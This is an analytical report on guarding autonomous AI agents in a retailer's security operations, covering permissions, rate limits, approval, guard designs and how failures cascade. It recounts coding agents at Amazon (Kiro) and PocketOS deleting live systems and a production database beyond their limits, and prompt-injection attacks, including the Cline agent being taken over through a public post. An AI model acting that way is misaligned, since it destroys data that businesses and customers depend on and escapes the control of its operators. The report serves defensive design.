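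The best reversible actions reverse automatically. For example, a 15-minute account lock expires even if everyone has forgotten about it. Software can also make deletion reversible by hiding the data immediately and erasing it two days later.

Reversing a command does not always reverse its effects. An engineer can reconnect a payment server in seconds, but customers who couldn't pay while it was disconnected may have bought elsewhere. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for security teams, lists disconnecting a computer among its irreversible, high-stakes actions. That classification makes sense if an action counts as reversible only when the company can recover what it lost in the meantime.

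The same design lets an agent read freely, but a second agent must check its reasoning before it takes a reversible step such as quarantining an inbox. If both agents read the same records, this check may add less protection than it seems to, because the same false explanation can mislead both.

### How many actions an hour

A *rate limit* caps the number of actions an agent can take in a period, and so caps the cost of a repeated mistake. Wrongly locking a staff account costs the retailer about $200, so a limit of five locks an hour keeps the loss to about $1,000 an hour. Without the limit, an agent that mistook a company-wide password change for an attack might lock 300 accounts in a few minutes, costing about $60,000.

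All copies of the agent must share one counter. The retailer needs about 28 copies to keep up with its alerts, and if each could lock five accounts an hour, together they could lock 140.

For servers, the number disconnected at any moment matters more than the rate at which the agent acts. A limit of three isolations a minute would let the agent disconnect all six checkout servers in two minutes. The retailer should instead allow it to have only one server isolated at a time.

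When the agent reaches a limit, the software should alert a person. *SoK* suggests watching for spikes in destructive actions and automatically reducing the agent's autonomy or pausing it when they occur. Limits also slow the agent's response to a large attack. If an intruder controls 50 staff accounts and the agent can lock only five an hour, the other 45 stay open until an engineer raises the limit or an hour passes.

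### The retailer's settings

With those four choices made, the retailer can decide where it needs a person. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) suggests matching an agent's autonomy to how critical the system is, and requiring approval, or "dual control" by two people, for high-impact actions. The retailer's limits might look like this:

| Action | Permitted targets | What staff can undo | Limit | Approval |
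|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search telemetry | All logs, measurements and traces, but no stored passwords | Nothing to undo | 100 searches per investigation | None |
| Restart a service | Checkout, stock and basket services | The service returns, but unfinished requests fail | Once per service per hour | None |
| Lock a staff account | Ordinary staff accounts | The lock expires after 15 minutes | Five an hour | None |
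| Lock a supplier's ordering account | Suppliers on a fixed list | Staff can unlock it, but may miss a delivery | One at a time | One person |
| Isolate a checkout server | The six checkout servers | Staff can reconnect it, but some orders are lost | One at a time | None, with trusted evidence |
| Isolate the payment server | That server only | Staff can reconnect it, but many orders are lost | Once a day | None, with trusted evidence; otherwise an engineer |
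| Tell a supplier to stop deliveries | One known contact per supplier | A correction may arrive too late | One per incident | One person |
| Delete data | No tool | – | – | – |

The restart limit also helps identify faults that an engineer should look at. If a service needs another restart within the hour, the first one probably didn't fix the fault.

### The Kiro disruption

Two incidents show what happens when a company gets these choices wrong. Both involved coding agents with permission to change or delete live systems, although no alert had started them.

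In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system without human intervention. According to *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* (Jacobs), four people told the Financial Times that the agent decided to delete and recreate the system's environment. The disruption lasted 13 hours. In response to the newspaper, Amazon said the disruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it.

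Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had misconfigured a *role* (a set of permissions) and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer involved had more permissions than usual.

Some employees disagreed, according to Landymore's *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*. They said the AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator, and that engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

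The two sides also disagreed about an earlier incident involving another AI tool. Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

### User error or agent error

Amazon's explanation accounts well for the extent of the damage. A role that allowed Kiro to delete the environment would also have allowed a person or a script to delete it, and a narrower role would have stopped any of them. In March 2026, Amazon gave a similar account of a separate incident in its online shop, saying its systems had allowed a user error to affect more than it should have.

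The misconfigured role doesn't explain why Kiro chose to delete the environment instead of making a smaller repair. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing this would require comparing errors per change for people and agents doing similar work, and neither Amazon's statement nor the employees' account includes those figures.

The employees' account explains why nobody stopped the deletion. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which supports them on this point. Kiro's request for authorisation is a weaker check than peer review because it can go to the engineer who gave the agent the task and already expects it to succeed.

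The two explanations are therefore compatible. Someone granted the agent too much access, the agent used it badly, and the process did not require another person to review the agent's actions. A company setting its own limits can address all three problems without deciding who was to blame.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent then destroyed the company's production data, according to the founder's account (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

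The agent found that a credential didn't match, and decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed deletions. The agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored with it, using one API request.

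The next day was a Saturday, and customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later recovered all the data. Railway kept separate disaster backups, and the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

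Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens did exist, but acknowledged that the page for creating them didn't make the choice clear. Either way, PocketOS had stored a token that gave access to its whole account, believing it gave access only to its domain settings.

Customers had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. Another customer had already lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee told them in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the recovery period applied only to the dashboard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the recovery period to the API.

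The agent also had written rules. Afterwards, it listed those it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Its statement is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model generates such an explanation after the event in the same way as any other text. The rule it quoted was also about Git, a program for tracking changes to code, but the agent had used Railway's API, so the model would have had to extend the rule to a case its author had not mentioned. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

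Several of the retailer's choices would have helped PocketOS. A set of narrow tools would not have included deletion, a token limited to the staging environment could not have reached the live database, and a two-day delay would have reduced the loss to an inconvenience. A rate limit would not have helped, because the agent needed only one request. Nor would it have helped in the Kiro disruption, if the agent deleted the environment in a single step.

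### Agent-Lock: checking a plan against company records

A company can also place software between the agent and its tools to check each action before it happens. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, workshop paper, February 2026) describes one such system, Agent-Lock, which treats the agent as an untrusted adviser. The model must submit each proposed action in a fixed format, with its target, the supporting evidence and a way to undo the action. Ordinary software then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person.

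The software consults records that the agent can't edit:

- The *asset list* shows how critical each computer is. Tier 0 contains the most important ones, such as the server that checks everyone's logins.
- *Identity records* show whether an account belongs to an administrator, an executive or another program.
- *Change records* show approved maintenance. If a server is busy because of a planned backup, they can stop the agent from killing the backup as a suspicious process.

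Agent-Lock also limits how many disruptive actions an agent can take on each computer and account, and blocks any sequence of actions that would cut off the company's monitoring or login systems.

Addington tested it on 50 artificial incidents, five times each, using GPT-4, a model from 2023:

| Result | No guard | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action taken against a real threat | 98% | 94% |
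| Wrong action on harmless but unusual activity | 14% | 0% |
| Wrong action on planted instructions or forged logs | 22% | 0% |

The zeros in the two wrong-action rows are based on only 15 different incidents per row, and 15 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%. The experiment tested the checks on single plans but not the budgets or the protection against harmful sequences.

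One of Addington's results is hard to reconcile with the others. When Addington switched off the check on where evidence came from, eight of ten planted instructions succeeded. But the failure rate with no guard at all was 22%, which implies that at most about a third of the planted instructions could have succeeded. The experiment supports checking the source of evidence but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much the check helps.

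The sample code for that check also has a gap. It looks up how trustworthy a source is but takes the source's name from the agent's own proposal, so a misled agent could attribute a visitor's claim to a trusted source. The retailer's software should retrieve the cited record itself and confirm what it contains.

Addington proves that Agent-Lock will never disrupt a Tier 0 computer if the asset list is correct, the tools do only what they are supposed to do, and an attacker can alter at most one log record per decision and cannot alter the list or the software. The proof is short because Agent-Lock's rule doesn't use the logs. It blocks any action whose target is listed as Tier 0, so the result depends much more on the accuracy of the list than on the logs, and would hold however many log records the attacker altered.

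Agent-Lock treats any computer missing from the list as Tier 0. This prevents accidental outages, but it would stop the agent from isolating an unknown computer that an intruder had plugged into the network. If the retailer put its payment server in Tier 0, the agent could never isolate that either, even with strong evidence of an attack. The retailer would do better to have the software refer both cases to a person.

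The checks added 54 milliseconds on average, while the model took 2 to 5 seconds to respond. A bigger drawback is that Agent-Lock blocked 6% of valid actions, which would mean about four refused repairs a week at ten real problems a day. Someone must also keep the lists and rules up to date, and Addington leaves measuring that effort to future work.

### GIRA: separating the proposal from the permission

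*Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* describes a similar design, the Guarded Incident Response Agent, or GIRA. One part proposes a tool call and another decides whether to authorise it. The second part can block the call, send it to a person or rewrite it, for example as a dry run, which reports what the action would change without changing anything. If the retailer's agent asked to isolate all six checkout servers, a dry run could show that the shop would close.

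The developer tested the design in 2,250 simulated runs, with five incidents, four kinds of planted instruction and nine versions of the system. With no guard, the planted instructions succeeded 64% of the time. With only policy checks and a required format, 4% still succeeded, because some instructions arrived in tool results. With the full system, which also looks for signs of planted instructions, none succeeded. A score for how widely the damage spread fell from 0.736 to 0.145.

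The simulation used a simple program in place of a language model, which is a good way to test the gate because the proposals stay the same from one version to the next. The simulation can't measure how often a real model would propose something harmful in a form that the gate accepts. False explanations are a particular worry because they contain no command to detect and can lead to an action that the policy permits.

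GIRA took 4.7 steps per incident, compared with 2.4 for the unguarded agent. If each step took a minute and an attacker did $5,000 of damage a minute, the extra steps would cost the retailer about $11,500 per real attack. That may be worth paying before isolating the payment server, since doing so by mistake costs $40,000. The retailer could use fewer checks before a 15-minute account lock.

### What human approval catches

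Agent-Lock and GIRA both refer difficult cases to people, so their safety partly depends on how carefully people check. The best recent figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

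A test with dangerous commands gives stronger evidence. According to Hyrax, Anthropic's testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and an automatic filter caught 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the filter's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic used these results to argue for its own product, which replaces many approvals with the filter. The people in its test were also checking coding commands rather than live incidents, and an engineer who knows that a request would disconnect the payment server may pay more attention. The filter's 89% detection rate doesn't measure how many safe commands it would block. Even so, a reviewer who misses more than four in five dangerous commands is a poor final safeguard. If people and the filter made independent mistakes, adding the people would reduce the share of dangerous commands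 that got through only from 11% to 9.5%.

The retailer can control how much work its reviewers have. Its agent flags about 209 alerts a day. If every flag produced a request for approval, checking them at three minutes each would take more than ten hours a day. With one reviewer on each of three shifts, each would see about 70 requests, which is past the point at which Anthropic's testers caught only 5%. Under the settings in the retailer's table, reviewers would see far fewer requests, because most actions either need no approval or are ones the agent has no tool to perform.

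People also need to see what they are approving. The PocketOS agent's request identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers. A person asked to approve it could have read every character without learning that the volume held the live database. For the payment server, the retailer's approval screen should show:

- what the server does and how many customers are using it
- which records support the action, and who could have written them
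- what the company loses if the alarm is false
- how to reverse the action, and what will remain lost

Grouping several steps into one request may also help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, and infers that they read plans more carefully. Some of the difference probably has another cause, since a developer may reject a safe plan just to get a different design.

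The retailer can test its reviewers by mixing deliberately wrong requests into the queue, making sure the software won't execute them, and counting how many the engineers reject. It also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request. A message to a supplier can wait until morning, but an unanswered request to isolate the payment server should go to a second engineer within minutes.

### Why one agent should not have all three powers

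In its "Agents Rule of Two", Meta proposes a limit on the combination of powers that an agent holds. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session:

1. It processes input from untrusted sources.
2. It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
3. It can change something or communicate with outsiders.

An attacker needs an agent to read untrusted input in order to influence it. To do the most serious harm, the attacker also needs the agent to have access to sensitive data and be able to change systems or send messages outside the company. The retailer's agent meets all three conditions, because it reads usernames typed by visitors, has access to customer accounts, and can isolate servers and message suppliers.

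Removing any one of them makes the agent less useful. If it can't read text from outsiders, it can't investigate customers' complaints. Without access to private data, it can answer general questions but can't examine the customer's account. If it can't act alone, somebody has to approve its actions at night. Oso, which sells access-control software, warns that following the rule rigidly can give users a poor experience because it restricts what the agent can do.

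The retailer could divide the work between two agents. One would read the customer's message and fill in a form with the account number and a choice from a fixed list, such as "possible data leak". The other would receive only the form and would have permission to act. An attacker could still cause a false report, but couldn't write a sentence that the second agent would read. However, the second agent would lose details that might have explained the fault. When those details matter, the retailer can use a single agent that reads the whole message and require a person to approve its actions.

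The Rule of Two addresses only prompt injection. Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion mentions no text from an outsider, so the agent may have complied with the rule when it deleted the database.

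## Tracing how one wrong action sets off others

Permissions and limits control what an agent does directly, but not what happens next. When the retailer's agent restarts a service, locks an account or sends a message, that action is itself an event. Monitoring software records it, other services react to it, and another agent may start work because of it. If the action was wrong, some of the reactions will probably be wrong too, even if every system works as its owner intended.

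A *cascade* is a sequence in which one failure or wrong action causes others in connected systems. Systems can also fail together because they share a component, without one failure causing another, but that problem needs different remedies.

### How a wrong action spreads

An action can protect one service and overload another. Suppose each of the six checkout servers is running at 85% of its capacity when the agent wrongly isolates one. The other five have to take over its traffic, which raises their load to 85% × 6/5 = 102% of capacity. Payments time out and customers retry, which adds more traffic. The agent then receives alerts about five slow servers. If it mistook the slowness for a sign of the intruder and isolated another server, the load on the remaining four would rise to 127.5%. The retailer's limit of one isolated server at a time would stop the second isolation, but not the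 overload from the first. To prevent that overload, software would have to check for spare capacity before the agent isolates any server.

Two automated systems can also get stuck in a loop. The retailer's agent asks a supplier to confirm a delivery, and the supplier's agent replies with a question. The reply arrives as a new message and starts the retailer's agent again. If each agent takes a minute to answer, they exchange 60 messages an hour, and this may not register as a fault in either company's monitoring.

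Some loops escalate as agents react to each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which one agent tries to keep products in stock and another tries to spend less on unsold goods. The finance agent delays purchase orders, so the stock agent marks every order as critical. The finance agent then requires approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. A limit on total daily spending would have been harder to get around than a limit on each order.

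False statements spread differently, because they often lose their qualifications as agents pass them on. Suppose a retailer's engineer approves a message asking a supplier to hold tonight's delivery because of a "possible break-in, about 30% likely". The supplier's agent records that the retailer has reported a break-in, then tells the delivery company that the retailer's systems are compromised. The delivery company's agent warns the retailer, whose own agent may treat the warning as independent confirmation, although it stems from the retailer's original message.

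A true statement can also mislead. In another example from Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages an electricity network reports that a substation is "stable", meaning no longer failing but still fragile. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. They do, and the substation fails again.

Finally, an attacker can move from one company to another through access that already exists. A supplier's software may collect the retailer's orders using a *token*, a string of characters that it presents in place of a password. Anyone who steals the token can do whatever it permits, without deceiving an agent or an employee.

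### Drawing the retailer's map

The retailer can start its map with the list of actions its agent may take. For each action, an engineer writes down who or what is affected, what that recipient does automatically in response, and where a person or a limit could interrupt the chain. The engineer then does the same for each recipient. A branch ends when it reaches a person who has to make a decision, or a system that does nothing automatically.

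The first round might look like this, assuming the retailer also uses a customer-support agent:

| The agent's action | What receives its effects | What happens automatically | What could interrupt the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the stock service | Checkout and basket services | They repeat failed requests, which may overload the stock service | A cap on repeated requests; one restart an hour |
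| Lock a staff account | Scheduled jobs that use the account | The jobs fail and open tickets, which start the agent again | The lock expires after 15 minutes |
| Isolate a checkout server | The other five servers | They take over its customers | A check for spare capacity; one server at a time |
| Isolate the payment server | Customers and the support agent | Customers complain, and the support agent offers refunds | A person approves refunds while payments are down |
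| Lock a supplier's ordering account | The supplier's order software | It finds no new orders and reduces production | A person approves the lock and phones the supplier |
| Tell a supplier to stop deliveries | The supplier's inbox agent | It cancels shipments and informs the delivery company | A person approves the message; the supplier phones back before cancelling |
| Write a diagnosis in a ticket | Agents that read the ticket later | They treat the diagnosis as evidence | A label shows who wrote it and whether anyone confirmed it |

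The map is useful in cases like the payment server, which the retailer lets its agent isolate without approval if the agent has trusted evidence. The engineers who set this rule weighed the cost of lost orders, but may not have considered that a support agent could then pay refunds to hundreds of customers who were never charged.

Engineers won't remember every link, but they can find some by restarting a service at a quiet hour and seeing which other systems produce alerts or tickets in the next ten minutes. Records of outgoing connections will show some of the companies that the retailer's software contacts. For the two actions that affect suppliers directly, the retailer has to ask them which software receives the effects and what it may do before a person gets involved. A supplier may not know, or may change its software a month later, so it is safer to assume the link is automatic if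 the question goes unanswered.

The retailer can also give each incident a number and include it in every message and ticket that results. If a warning from the delivery company carries the number of an incident already under investigation, software can recognise it as the retailer's own alert coming back. This works only if the companies in between keep the number.

### How far a cascade is likely to go

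The map gives the possible links, and a simple model can estimate how many wrong actions they would produce. Suppose each wrong action sends *k* signals to other systems, and each signal causes another wrong action with probability *q*. The average number of wrong actions that follow directly from one is:

*R* = *kq*

On average, the first wrong action leads directly to *R* others. Those lead to *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the first action, is:

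1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

If each wrong action sends four signals, and each signal has a 20% chance of causing another wrong action, *R* is 0.8 and the expected total is five wrong actions. If the chance rises to 30%, *R* is 1.2. Each round is then larger on average than the one before, and the cascade may keep growing until something outside the model stops it. With the chance still at 30%, halving the signals to two gives an *R* of 0.6 and an expected total of 2.5.

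| Signals per wrong action (*k*) | Chance that each causes another (*q*) | *R* | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 24% | 0.96 | 25 |
| 4 | 30% | 1.2 | No finite value |
| 2 | 30% | 0.6 | 2.5 |

When *R* is close to 1, a small error in *q* causes a large error in the expected total. Between the first two rows, *q* rises by four percentage points and the expected total becomes five times as large. The retailer is unlikely to know *q* that precisely, so it should aim for an *R* well below 1.

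Loops are a special case in which each message causes at most one reply, so *k* is 1 and *R* can't exceed 1. But if two agents answer 98% of each other's messages, *R* is 0.98 and the average exchange is 50 messages long. A limit of three automatic replies per conversation would end the exchange much sooner.

Individual cascades vary widely around these averages. With four signals and a *q* of 20%, there is a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that nothing follows the first wrong action, while a few cascades run to dozens of actions. Even when *R* is 1.2, about 60% of cascades die out by themselves if the signals act independently. A company with that *R* would see three cascades in a row die out about 21% of the time, and could easily conclude that it was not at risk.

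### Reducing the signals or the reactions

The retailer has more control over *k* than over *q*. It decides how many systems and companies its agent notifies, while each recipient decides how readily to act on a message. The retailer can influence *q* by sending the underlying record with the message, stating how certain it is, and asking suppliers to confirm by phone before they cancel anything.

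Sending fewer signals risks holding back true warnings. If an intruder really is placing false orders, the supplier needs to know before it ships the goods. The retailer could have its agent warn only the affected supplier and let a person handle the others. It could also separate messages that only inform from those that request an action, though this helps only if the supplier's agent treats the two differently.

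Tests can put an upper limit on *q*. Suppose the retailer and its suppliers send 60 realistic false warnings to test copies of the suppliers' agents, and none causes a wrong action. By the earlier calculation for wrong actions, the retailer could be 95% confident that *q* is below about 5%. With four signals, *R* would be at most 0.2 and the expected total at most 1.25. These limits hold only if the test warnings resemble those the agent would send during a real incident.

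Stopping the agent quickly matters when *R* is above 1. The retailer allows four minutes for an investigation. If each round takes that long, an *R* of 1.2 leads to an average of about 10 wrong actions after 20 minutes and 32 after 40, so somebody who can halt the agent within a few minutes prevents most of the damage. When *R* is 0.6, most cascades end before anyone could intervene.

### What the model leaves out

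The model gives every action the same *k* and *q*, but a restart may affect two services, while a message to a large supplier may affect hundreds of its other customers. The retailer can improve the estimate by adding up a separate probability for each link on its map. Four links with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 5% and 5% give an *R* of 0.8, the same as four links at 20%, but the retailer would know to work on the 50% link first. The sum covers only one action, and the actions it sets off may have a higher *R*.

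The percentages for cascades that die out also assume that recipients react independently. If all four run the same model, they may all accept a false warning or all reject it. The average number of direct successors is still 0.8, but there is now a 20% chance of four wrong actions and an 80% chance of none.

The retailer has only six checkout servers and a limited number of suppliers, so no cascade can grow forever. A recipient may also receive the same false claim from two sources and become more likely to accept it, which would raise *q* as the cascade spreads.

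The model's largest omission is the amount of harm each action does. It counts a 15-minute account lock and a cancelled month of deliveries as one wrong action each. A wrong action that sets off only one other can do more damage than one that sets off twenty, as happened to the games website itch.io.

### A report about one page takes down a website

In December 2024, itch.io, which distributes independent games, went offline after a complaint about one page. A user had apparently made a fan page for *Funko Fusion*, a game based on the toy company Funko's products. BrandShield, which looks for misuse of its clients' brands, found and reported the page.

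Leaf Corcoran, who runs itch.io, gave his account of the outage in Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024). BrandShield sent separate reports to Linode, which hosted the site, and to iwantmyname, the registrar that managed its web address. Corcoran removed the reported page, disabled the user's account and replied to both companies. Linode closed the case, but iwantmyname never answered him and disabled the whole domain about five or six days after the reports arrived.

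BrandShield described its detection software as "AI-driven", but it may not have been a language model. On a page advertising its service, BrandShield says its AI identifies and ranks threats, while its in-house lawyers handle every takedown. If it also worked that way in 2024, people chose to send the reports. Corcoran thought the software had probably been set to remove every unauthorised use of the brand. The last step, disabling the domain, was probably automatic. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, itch.io said the registrar's system had "likely" disabled it because nobody had read the confirmation that the page was gone.

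BrandShield and Funko said they had asked for the removal of one page, not the whole site, and BrandShield blamed the service providers for the shutdown. BrandShield also told Gizmodo that its AI had correctly identified infringing content. Corcoran mainly complained that the reports alleged "fraud and phishing" when the issue was a trademark. Both could be right if the software found a real infringement but the report put it in a more serious category that led the registrar to act.

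The choice of recipient also made the outcome worse. A registrar can switch off a domain but can't remove a single page from a website, so a report about one page could lead only to no action or to the loss of the whole domain. The retailer should check its map for the same mismatch. For example, a request to stop one delivery shouldn't go to a system that can only suspend the whole account.

This case also supports, to some extent, using language models in such systems. The registrar needed something to read Corcoran's reply, and a model could probably have understood that he had removed the page. An agent with no power to disable domains could have passed the reply to a person before the deadline.

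### Stolen access at Salesloft Drift

The Salesloft Drift thefts of 2025 spread without anyone having to believe a false statement. Salesloft sells Drift, a chat assistant for company websites. Customers connect Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. For each connection, Drift holds a token that gives it access to the customer's data.

An attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. The attacker later reached Drift's cloud systems and stole customers' tokens. Between 8 and 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from those customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat-intelligence team, which investigated the thefts, estimated that more than 700 organisations might have been affected.

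Drift uses AI to talk to website visitors, but the thefts did not depend on a mistake by a language model, because the attacker needed only Drift's tokens. People broke into the systems and chose what to steal. Ordinary software at Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were valid. People at Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

The number of signals was very large in this case because one break-in opened hundreds of accounts. Almost every valid token would have worked, so the first round alone was larger than most cascades in the model ever become. The attacker also searched the copied data for passwords and keys to other services, which could have started another round.

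The retailer's map therefore needs entries for access that other companies hold, as well as for actions its own agent takes. Each outside token's entry should list what data the token can reach, when it expires and who can cancel it at night. If the agent's software holds suppliers' tokens, the retailer is in Salesloft's position, and an attacker who breaks into that software could reach all those suppliers.

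### The issue-handling agent at Cline

A language model did take one of the steps in the 2026 compromise of Cline, a coding tool. Cline's developers used an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports and requests in the tool's public code repository. Anyone could post there, and the agent could run commands after reading a post. This is close to the combination of powers that Meta's Rule of Two is meant to prevent.

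On 9 February, a security researcher, Adnan Khan, published an account of how an attacker could use text in a post to take control of the agent and obtain the credentials for releasing Cline's software. Cline removed the vulnerable process and tried to cancel the credentials, but left one working. On 17 February, someone used a stolen credential to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. The altered version had about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline replaced it.

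The model treated an outsider's text as an instruction and ran commands. Ordinary software started the agent whenever someone posted, accepted the stolen credential and installed the extra program on users' computers. People had given the agent too much access and failed to cancel the exposed credential. Cline had switched off the agent before the altered version came out, but this did not stop the cascade.

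Software updates can spread a compromise much further. In March 2026, attackers put a backdoor in LiteLLM, a component that connects many agent frameworks to language models. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), the compromised version was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in three hours. The number of affected companies may be lower, since one company's build software may download a package many times a day. But each download can install the backdoor without anyone at the receiving company making a decision.

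### Two definitions of cascading failure

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of security risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which includes cascading failures (OWASP, 2025). *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by one of the project's leaders, quotes a draft of the list, which describes a cascading failure as a fault or malicious event spreading across linked agents, whose automatic actions increase the harm. SC Media reports that OWASP treats rapid spread, feedback and movement between customers of the same service as signs of such a failure.

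In a report published by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and colleagues define *cascading reliability failures* more narrowly. An agent that is good at difficult tasks makes an unexpected mistake on an easy one, and other agents accept the result and build on it. In their example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". One agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, another reorganises the factory, and a third books trucks and warehouses.

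OWASP's definition includes attacks, whereas Gradient's starts with an agent's own error. Gradient also assumes that one organisation controls all the agents, and leaves business partners to future work. The retailer could use Gradient's definition to examine links between its own agents, but would need OWASP's broader definition for links to suppliers.

Neither definition fits the three cases well. At itch.io, the damaging last step probably came from a simple automatic rule. The Drift attacker used stolen tokens, and the Cline compromise involved one agent followed by ordinary release software. No case involved one company's language-model agent misleading another company's agent into a wrong action. The retailer would therefore miss important routes if it mapped only the links between agents.

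The evidence behind OWASP's list is mixed. In the post announcing it, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote that the ten risks "are not theoretical", but they named examples for only six, and cascading failures was not one of them. The slides by Sotiropoulos illustrate cascading failures with a detection agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, after which other agents shut down services. This closely resembles what could happen at the retailer, but the slides don't connect it to a real company. Their explanation of how cascades start also repeats, almost word for word, their explanation of how attackers plant false information in an agent's memory, so it doesn't explain how a failure spreads from one agent to the next.

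OWASP has since collected more real cases. Help Net Security reports that OWASP's 2026 review of agent security draws on recorded vulnerabilities, suppliers' warnings and breach reports, whereas the previous edition listed plausible threats. A separate OWASP round-up for April to June 2026 describes six cases in which AI integrations, coding tools and browser agents turned ordinary inputs or delegated access into security problems. As summarised, these cases are more like what happened at Cline than a chain of agents misleading one another.

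Gradient's account is based on research into model behaviour, such as sensitivity to small changes in wording. The report presents its examples of cascades as hypothetical. Its important empirical claim is that an agent typically accepts another agent's mistake without questioning it.

Experiments suggest that whether one agent's error sets off others depends heavily on the model and on how the agents are connected. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises MAS-FIRE, a study that deliberately introduced 15 types of fault into groups of agents. When the fault was blind trust in another agent, GPT-5 scored 6.3% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes GPT-5's low score to its strict compliance with instructions, so a model that follows instructions well may also pass on errors more readily. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave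 differently.

The study also found that groups in which each agent only passes its work to the next were extremely vulnerable, while groups that worked in repeated rounds scored 79% to 91%. The retailer could apply this by letting its remediation agent send a diagnosis back with a question before acting on it. It would need to limit the number of rounds, because the two agents could otherwise question each other indefinitely.

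## Estimating whether many organisations' agents could fail at once

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost roughly $136 billion in value. Prices recovered almost as fast once AP and the White House denied the report. People did some of the selling, but commentators attributed much of it to trading programs. Some of these scanned the news for alarming words, and others reacted to the falling prices.

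The programs that read the news belonged to separate firms and could make the same mistake without communicating. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several systems fail together because they share an input, a component or a weakness, without one failure causing another. The programs that reacted to prices were part of a cascade, because the first sales triggered theirs. Real incidents often combine the two, but a company has to guard against each separately. The retailer could cut every automatic link to its suppliers and still lose its deliveries if one false report misled all the suppliers' agents on the same morning.

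### What organisations share

Agents at different companies may run on the same model. If a false explanation in a log misleads the retailer's agent, it will probably also mislead another company's agent that runs on that model, and an attacker can send it to both. When a supplier replaces the model, every customer's agent changes, perhaps on the same day.

Agents may also read the same information feed, as the trading programs did. Many security teams subscribe to lists of network addresses that attackers are thought to use. If one of these lists wrongly included a payment company's address, agents at hundreds of shops might block it, and each would appear to have good evidence for doing so.

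Finally, companies share service providers. When a cloud company fails, its customers' agents can lose their logs, email or model at the same time. Most of these agents will stop. Some may do more harm by continuing, because an agent can mistake a failed search for one that found nothing.

### The same average, a different worst month

Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 1% chance that their agent fails seriously in a given month. On average, 10 of them will have a serious failure each month, whether or not the failures are connected. Connections between failures change how much the monthly number varies around that average.

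Let *n* be the number of organisations, *p* the chance that each one fails, and *ρ* the correlation between any two. A correlation of 0 means that one failure doesn't change the chance of another, and a correlation of 1 means that the two always fail together. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the monthly total varies, is:

√(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*])

| Correlation | Average number of failures | Standard deviation | If one organisation fails, chance that a particular other one does too |
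|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 11% |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 100% |

In the last row, one cause accounts for every failure, so there is a 99% chance that no organisation fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. Even the tiny correlation in the second row more than triples the standard deviation, because it applies to each of the almost 500,000 pairs of organisations.

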